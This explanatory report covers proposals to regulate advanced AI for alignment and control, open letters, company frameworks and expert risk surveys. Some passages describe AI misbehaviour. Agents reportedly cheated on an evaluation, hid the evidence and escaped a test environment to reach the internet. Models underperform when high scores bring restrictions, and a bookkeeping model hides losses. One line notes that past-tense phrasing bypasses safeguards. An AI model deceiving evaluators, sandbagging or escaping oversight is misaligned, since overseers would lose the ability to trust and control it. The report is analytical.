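# Regulating advanced AI for alignment and control, and how far there is agreement on the risks and the remedy

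## What it means to require that advanced AI be aligned and controlled

Proposals to regulate advanced AI for alignment and control ask governments to ensure that the most capable AI systems do what people intend, and that people can stop those systems when they do not. Such proposals have multiplied since November 2023, when governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, commissioned a recurring scientific assessment of the technology. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts to define many of the terms in the debate.

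Advanced AI systems are general-purpose, so one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. Engineers train these models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They build a large network of numerical connections, feed it text, images and other data, and let a training procedure adjust the connections until the outputs score well. As a result, developers cannot fully predict what a new model will do or reliably explain why it gave a particular answer. Many models now also run as agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent with access to a company's servers can do damage before anyone has read its output, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window does nothing until a person acts on it.

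### Alignment and control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Control is people's ability to oversee, correct, restrict or shut down the system, whatever its goals. "Goal" here means a pattern in what a system does, whether or not the system is conscious.

An AI system can be aligned but uncontrolled. Suppose a hospital hands its medicine orders to a system that pursues exactly what the pharmacists want. After two years, the staff have forgotten the old procedure, the suppliers accept orders from no other source, and nobody, including the vendor, knows how to turn the system off. This causes no trouble until a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet and someone urgently needs to correct an order. A system can also be misaligned but controlled. Suppose an accounting firm tests a bookkeeping model that hides losses because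 tidy accounts earned high scores in training. The firm runs it on a machine with no network connection, gives it invented accounts, and can delete it at any moment. The model harms no one unless somebody connects it to a client's books.

A law can require alignment or control, but each needs different evidence. An inspector can test a shutdown procedure by using it. Alignment is harder to inspect, because a model can behave well throughout training for the wrong reason. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Sometimes developers specify a goal that poorly reflects what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In other cases the training signal is sound, but the model generalises wrongly from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always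 lay in the same place, so nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it had learned to find coins or to go to that place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Researchers treat alignment and control as separate fields of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda that the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, has one part on building trustworthy systems and another on controlling them. People drafting regulation have reason to require both, since either can fail. Developers cannot yet give firm, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour, and a shutdown procedure that works on today's model may not work on a more capable one.

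### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's authority and nobody can readily stop it. Authors differ on how severe a situation must be to count, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreement about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, the most extreme being human extinction. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, which covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

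Both groups name the same three ingredients: the capability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that capability, and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. Of these, a deploying company chooses the environment most directly. The environment covers how critical the connected systems are, what the AI system can reach (the internet, cloud computers, other software), and what it has permission to do, such as run code or move money.

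In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had autonomously breached the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test. According to the UN panel's brief, which Common Dreams quoted in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents had pursued a goal that no developer assigned, which was to cheat on the evaluation and conceal the evidence. In doing so they escaped a restricted test environment and reached the internet. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. People halted the incident, so it does not meet the stricter definition. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned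 that stopping these agents gives no assurance that more capable ones could be stopped.

### Misuse, misaligned behaviour and error

AI systems can do harm in ways that need different remedies. In deliberate misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, for example by having it write malware. The system may be doing what its user wants, so the remedies are to limit access, refuse certain requests and prosecute offenders. In ordinary error, the system lacks knowledge, misreads a request or makes a random mistake, as when a chatbot invents a court case. In misaligned behaviour, the system works competently towards something its developers or users did not intend.

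Error and misalignment can look alike from outside. A more competent model usually makes fewer errors, but the UN panel's brief warns that better planning and problem-solving do not cure misalignment and can strengthen it, because the system becomes better at pursuing the bad objective. A regulator who treats every failure as a product defect to be fixed in the next, more capable version could therefore make misalignment worse.

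Real cases often combine these causes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that a malicious person can make a model misaligned by corrupting its training, and that commercial pressure can push a company to deploy a system before testing it enough. They also describe systemic risks, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which can arise even when every individual system behaves as intended. Rules on alignment and control do little to address these systemic risks. For the other risks, drafters have a practical reason not to make a duty depend on the cause of a failure, because the causes overlap and a company may have to report an incident long before anyone knows whether a user, a bug or the model's goals caused it.

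### Frontier models, compute, evaluations and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since capability is hard to measure before a model exists, lawmakers usually define the category by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into producing the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one adjustable connection strength) to process each token, or word fragment, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Total training compute is then roughly:

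6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Legal thresholds are close to this figure, at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A count of training operations is useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it misses the compute a finished model uses while it works on an answer, which developers now also increase to improve results.

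An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. In others, called red-teaming, people search for ways to make the model misbehave. Neither kind establishes much by itself. Researchers have bypassed safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. A good result is also weak evidence of safety when the model can recognise the test. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower after being told that a high score would bring restrictions.

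A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. Most consist of if-then commitments, such as a commitment to tighten security and monitoring before release if an evaluation finds that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and their contents vary a good deal. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's top risk tier required halting further development until safeguards met a set standard, while NVIDIA's required a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, which could be the company's own ethics committee.

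So far most of these plans rest on voluntary commitments. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, but a company can change a plan it wrote itself, and may face little penalty beyond a damaged reputation for breaking it. A legal duty also applies to companies that never volunteered, and a public authority can enforce it. Some measures combine the two, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but serves as a guide to complying with a binding law.

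### The case for government action

The usual argument for replacing promises with duties has three premises, and each meets a serious objection.

One argument for regulation is that a developer collects the revenue from a model, while much of the damage from a failure may fall on people who never used it. For example, someone whose face appears in fabricated sexual images is harmed, but the company whose model made the images does not bear that loss. Economists expect companies in this position to spend less on prevention than society would want. Opponents can reply that tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies, and that a company that expects to lose lawsuits has a reason to take care. This is a good answer for ordinary injuries. It is weaker where victims cannot trace the harm to a design choice, or where the developer, the firm that built the application and the user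 can each blame another. It hardly works for a catastrophe, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

Another premise is that competition penalises caution. A developer that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. But several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without being legally required to, and in 2025 some added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Competition evidently leaves room for some caution, but it is unclear how much or for how long, because there is little evidence on whether the voluntary measures work over time. The premise also complicates the case for national rules. A national rule eases the pressure among the companies it binds, but it may give companies abroad an advantage, which governments that see AI as a strategic asset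 will be reluctant to accept.

The last premise is that developers hold most of the evidence. They know what data went into a model, what problems arose and the results of internal tests, and they have internal systems more capable than anything on sale. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work, since developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies object that some secrecy is legitimate because it protects intellectual property and makes models more secure. A deeper objection is that if companies understand the technology so much better than officials do, officials are likely to write bad rules. Both objections concern the form of regulation more than the need for it. A developer can show sensitive material to a regulator in confidence, and a law can let the company choose its methods and have someone else check the results.

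The gap in evidence is enough to justify disclosure and outside checks, even if one doubts the argument's other two premises. Limits on development need much more justification, including good reason to think that the harm to outsiders would be grave.

### The evidence dilemma

Good evidence about the risks of advanced AI is hard to get in time to act on it. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. According to UN India's *AI explained*, the technology may already have changed by the time enough data exists.

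Lawmakers risk requiring something developers cannot do. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). They had a point about models whose files anyone can download, since a developer cannot recall the copies. Lawmakers dropped the requirement from the bill's successor, SB 53. Waiting for stronger evidence is also risky. An official who decided to wait after reading in February 2026 that current systems could not cause loss of control would have had about five months before the Hugging Face disclosure.

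One partial solution is to begin with rules that mainly produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a law of this kind, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It makes early action less risky, because a badly designed disclosure rule does less damage than a badly designed ban. However, it does not settle what a government may do once the evidence is alarming.

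Anyone drafting a regime has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Which developers and models do the rules cover, and what must those developers publish?
2. Which failures must they report to the government, and how quickly?
3. Who checks their claims?
4. Who can stop a model, and on what grounds?
5. Should the law limit the pace of development?
6. What kind of body supervises all this?
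7. Which powers belong to states, to nations and to international bodies?

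## Who has called for regulation and what they asked for

Scientists, campaigners, AI company employees and the companies themselves have all publicly called for governments to act on advanced AI. They asked for quite different things, though news reports tend to describe all the calls as demands to slow AI down. Readers can compare the calls by checking who signed, what action they want, who should take it, by when, and how an outsider could verify that it happened. Many calls have impressive signatories but don't specify most of the other details, and any government could claim to have met a request such as "take AI risk seriously".

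Signing a statement shows agreement only with its text. Organisers, journalists and even other signatories often read more into a short statement than it contains.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said the pause should be "public and verifiable". It also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and said that such review was needed now. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

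The request specified what should be done, by whom and when, but it was weak on compliance because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" or could make a lab take part. Nine days later the institute had to explain, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it did not mean a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale. No leading lab announced a pause. The signatories had also asked governments for new regulatory authorities devoted to AI, liability rules for harm caused by AI, and more public money for safety research, as Fortune (2023) reported. These requests have lasted better than the pause, and versions of them appear in the companies' own proposals of 2026.

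Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, asked people to sign a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head those companies, also signed. Executives from Microsoft and Google did too, but none from Meta, according to the organisers' post *Statement on AI Extinction*.

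The sentence does not specify an action, who should take it or a deadline, which is probably why competitors could sign it together. It is good evidence that the signatories thought the risk deserved attention, but no evidence that they agreed on a remedy. The organisers aimed only to make extreme risks an acceptable subject for public discussion.

### Red lines and superintelligence, 2025

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They urged governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on limits to what AI systems may do and what people may do with them. Several were current or former employees of Baidu, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. This call has the clearest deadline of all, but the signatories did not list the limits they wanted. It will therefore be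 easier to check whether an agreement exists than to judge whether it is a good one, since governments could comply on paper by prohibiting something that nobody intended to build.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. The institute said in its newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed, including eight Nobel laureates, researchers at four leading AI companies, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

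Even prominent signatories disagreed about what they had signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, as The Daily Beast reported. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are defensible, because the prohibition would work like a very demanding licence if scientists could reach consensus within a few years, but would be permanent if they never could. The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus, how public support would be measured, or which authority would impose the prohibition. Anyone drafting a law from it would have to settle these questions, and each choice would lose the support of some signatories.

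### The employees' letter and the statement about Anthropic, 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its model training after the breach, and that Altman said companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. But competition gave each lab a reason to wait for the others.

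The signatories all worked at companies building frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, including Amodei. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In their letter, employees of the biggest AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a plea to slow AI down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more exactly that the tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary. A government could therefore do everything the employees asked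 without slowing anything, for example by paying for research into how to verify that a rival has stopped a training run. The letter is important more for its signatories than for its request, because they would have to carry out a slowdown and they told a government that the means to do so did not yet exist.

OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced its statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, the first in a series of pacing proposals that autumn, and Altman publicly agreed. Their companies kept releasing more advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

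In November, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement about the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The only demand is that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power", where "we" presumably means investors, employees and the public. The statement attacks the credibility of a company that lobbies for regulation, but it asks for no law or government action, so people with any view of regulation could sign it.

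At least 80 prominent people had signed the petition when it launched, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* pointed out that supporters of faster AI progress also signed.

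The charge about weakened pledges has a factual basis, since in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development on its own if safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that the listing went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, while the list of signatories grew past 1,000. It also describes a more concrete attempt to constrain the companies, a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over loss-of-control risks. The groups asked a court to stop conduct that they call "blatantly illegal".

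### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The two companies' policy papers of June 2026 are much longer than any open letter, and they specify who would do what. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, a good time to influence Congress. Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision reading of it for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that President Trump's executive order on advanced AI had come out the day before and that Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

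OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common elements of state laws in California, New York and Illinois as a national minimum. Large developers would:

- evaluate severe risks, including loss of control and progress towards AI that improves itself
- publish safety frameworks and reports on how they apply them
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models
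- secure the files that contain their unreleased models, and protect employees who raise concerns.

Once this law was in place, Congress would bar states from regulating the same risks.

OpenAI would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, permanent. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that this preference for a civilian body departs from the executive order, which put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. CAISI could recommend changes, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed a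 legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Anthropic's proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, goes further on enforcement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why the company changed its position. In 2023 and 2024 he feared that early rules would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws. He now thinks the risks are clear, mainly because Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, proved so capable at finding security flaws in software. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, and wants unsafe releases "blocked or reversed".

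Anthropic (2026) sets out a framework that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It addresses the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could amplify the other three. Each developer would publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted version, test the most capable models and publish a review. Developers would report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also asks that Congress displace state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and then only on the specific functions that the federal law takes over.

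Anthropic offers options for a power to block releases instead of a single recommendation. In the main option, a government agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or didn't have enough time and access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, and could also forbid it from acting on its own judgement of the risk.

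If an evaluator found that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon even with its safeguards on, OpenAI's plan would still let the developer release the model, as long as it published the finding and its response. The developer would face public criticism and perhaps lawsuits, since OpenAI does not ask for blanket immunity. Under Anthropic's plan the evaluator could not block the release either, but the finding would give the agency grounds to act.

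OpenAI's plan is stricter on timing, however. The government would evaluate a model before its release, whereas Anthropic asks developers to engage an evaluator "regularly" and does not require the review to be finished before a model goes on sale. Under Anthropic's plan, a model could reach customers first and face restrictions later. In aviation, an aircraft design needs approval before it carries passengers. A legislator could combine OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's consequences to make a law tougher than either proposal.

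OpenAI's leaders returned to the subject on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose two principles for shared industry standards, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises. The first is that the limits should change as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow, and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models pass a capability threshold.

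To set the thresholds they favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The measure is easy to compute and precise, but it has gaps that matter for a legal threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the company leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The demand is therefore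 more ambitious than the June blueprint but much less specific, and it is unclear to whom developers would have to demonstrate safety.

### The calls sorted by demand

| Demand | Who asks for it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | OpenAI and Anthropic, June 2026 | Published safety frameworks, risk assessments and reports of incidents to government |
| Testing | OpenAI, June 2026 | By CAISI, before release, once it has the capacity |
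| | Anthropic, June 2026 | By an independent evaluator, regularly |
| Power to stop a model | Anthropic, June 2026 | By an agency, possibly only through a court |
| Slower pace | Pause letter, 2023 | At once, for at least six months |
| | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools only, for possible later use |
| | Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Limits at capability thresholds not yet set |
| Prohibition | Red lines call, 2025 | Of certain AI behaviours and uses, by the end of 2026 |
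| | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |

The extinction statement and the statement about Anthropic do not fit in the table because neither proposes a rule. Only Anthropic explicitly asks for a power to stop an individual model, although a prohibition would be hard to enforce without that power. A government would also need disclosure and testing to enforce a ban on superintelligence, because it would have to know who was close to building it. Campaigners for a ban therefore have some use for the companies' milder proposals, even if they reject them as a substitute for a ban.

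### The objection from self-interest

A company that asks for regulation may be asking for rules that suit it. Lawfare advised policymakers to consider Amodei's views with some scepticism because he has "significant skin in the game". Critics suspect several motives. One is to gain an advantage over small rivals, which compliance costs hurt more than large companies that can afford lawyers and auditors. Another is to head off stricter rules by supporting mild ones. According to Mint, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. Amodei acknowledges "mixed feelings" about California's vetoed SB 1047, which he attributes to his fear of premature rules. Critics also suspect that talk of safety is marketing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic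 has used a "veneer of safety" to sell itself and has neglected the harm that current chatbots do.

The usual reply is that a self-interested motive does not make a proposal wrong. Companies that want to be careful gain from a rule that also binds their competitors, and so does the public. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If that is true, its interest in common standards is selfish but reasonable. Critics can have interests too. The signatories of the statement about Anthropic include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

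This reply is sound, but it gives legislators no reason to adopt a company's draft unchanged. They can check whom each clause would burden. The suspicion about small rivals is weak, at least for Anthropic's framework, because its revenue and spending thresholds exempt start-ups and cover Anthropic itself. Penalties that rise with global revenue, and evaluators who are free to publish criticism, would also burden the company that proposed them.

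Other clauses deserve more suspicion. OpenAI would gain from its proposal to displace state laws and from the rule that lets it release a model when an underfunded CAISI runs late. Anthropic would gain if the agency could never act on its own assessment of risk, because the agency would then rely on what the developer and its evaluator chose to report. Anthropic concedes that companies may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

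## How far experts agree on the risks

Claims about whether experts agree on the dangers of advanced AI mean little unless they specify which experts, what outcome they expect, by what date and with what probability. This applies both to supporters of regulation, who often say that experts agree, and to opponents, who say that they are divided. It also helps to know what the experts were told to assume, because forecasts of harm should be higher if they assume no new safeguards than if they allow for whatever safeguards are likely.

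The choice of respondents can by itself determine a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll of people who attended a Harvard lecture based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the lecture. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after it, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad rose from about 50% to 70%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a lecture on the subject, and their version of the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

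Agreement with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 varies just as widely. Before the lecture, 93% of this audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. The survey is now dated, since its respondents had not seen today's systems, but people still quote it more than any other. Each respondent saw at most one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

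| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean in the first row is about three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. For example, five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would have the same median (5%) and mean (16.2%). In the survey, half the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the overall mean up to 16.2%.

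Campaigners and their opponents can therefore correctly cite very different estimates of the risk from the same researchers, a mean of 16% or a median of 5%, but neither figure represents a consensus. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

Optimism and pessimism overlapped among the researchers. Asked separately about the long-run effects of AI that matches people at most tasks, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more.

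Only 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, which is normal for a survey this large but could bias the results in either direction. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer, while people who think the field is dangerous may never have joined it. Grace and colleagues also point out that expertise in AI does not imply skill at forecasting.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

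Later surveys asked about nearer dates and smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries and judged 24 kinds of risk between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

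Assuming no new safeguards, the participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years. Their highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. They put misalignment at about 17%. With cost-effective safeguards, their estimates for these three risks fell to about 12%, 12% and 9%.

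These numbers can't simply be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and are not independent. An AI system that helps someone design a pathogen, for example, could count under both of the top two headings. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference and did not ask for a combined estimate.

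The figures are also means, so a few alarmed participants can raise them, just as in the 2023 survey. Typical expectations of harm were near the middle of the scale, and participants disagreed most about how likely catastrophic harm was. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The panel agreed that many things could go badly wrong, but when everyone chose three top concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

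The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth round of questions, from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

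The same experts can expect a serious AI disaster and still think one that threatens civilisation unlikely. They gave much lower figures for a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming AI progresses slowly to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

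*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US-based practitioners from late April to mid-July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. A quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

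The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. This is a reason for caution, but the way people have presented the results is a larger problem. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili told the audience at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate of the probability was 33%, so the typical respondent thought it probably would not. According to the foreword, a majority already put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

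### How wording moves the answers

In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities of extinction than those who were asked about AI advances in general. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, and it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

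Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction from AI as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. In a world of 8 billion people, the first answer implies an expected 400 million deaths and the second about 530. A cost-benefit analysis is unreliable when one of its inputs is this uncertain.

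The respondents in that experiment were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might protect them from such a large swing. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which makes it less likely that a few examples of rare events would sharply lower those numbers. Even so, the 5% figure is not a measurement, and comparisons within one survey, such as experts against the public or slow progress against rapid progress, are safer because all the respondents saw the same wording.

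### Where agreement on the risk stops

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest to a joint position, although Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence and did not take a vote. They agreed on the conditions that would make loss of control possible and that the systems of 2025 did not meet them, but not on how likely loss of control is in future. They reported that expert opinion ranges from considering such scenarios implausible to considering them likely enough to deserve attention, given their potential severity.

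The surveys show a similar pattern when one arranges the outcomes roughly by severity.

| Outcome | Date | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute, experts |
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the equivalent, from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | Mean 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
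| More than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
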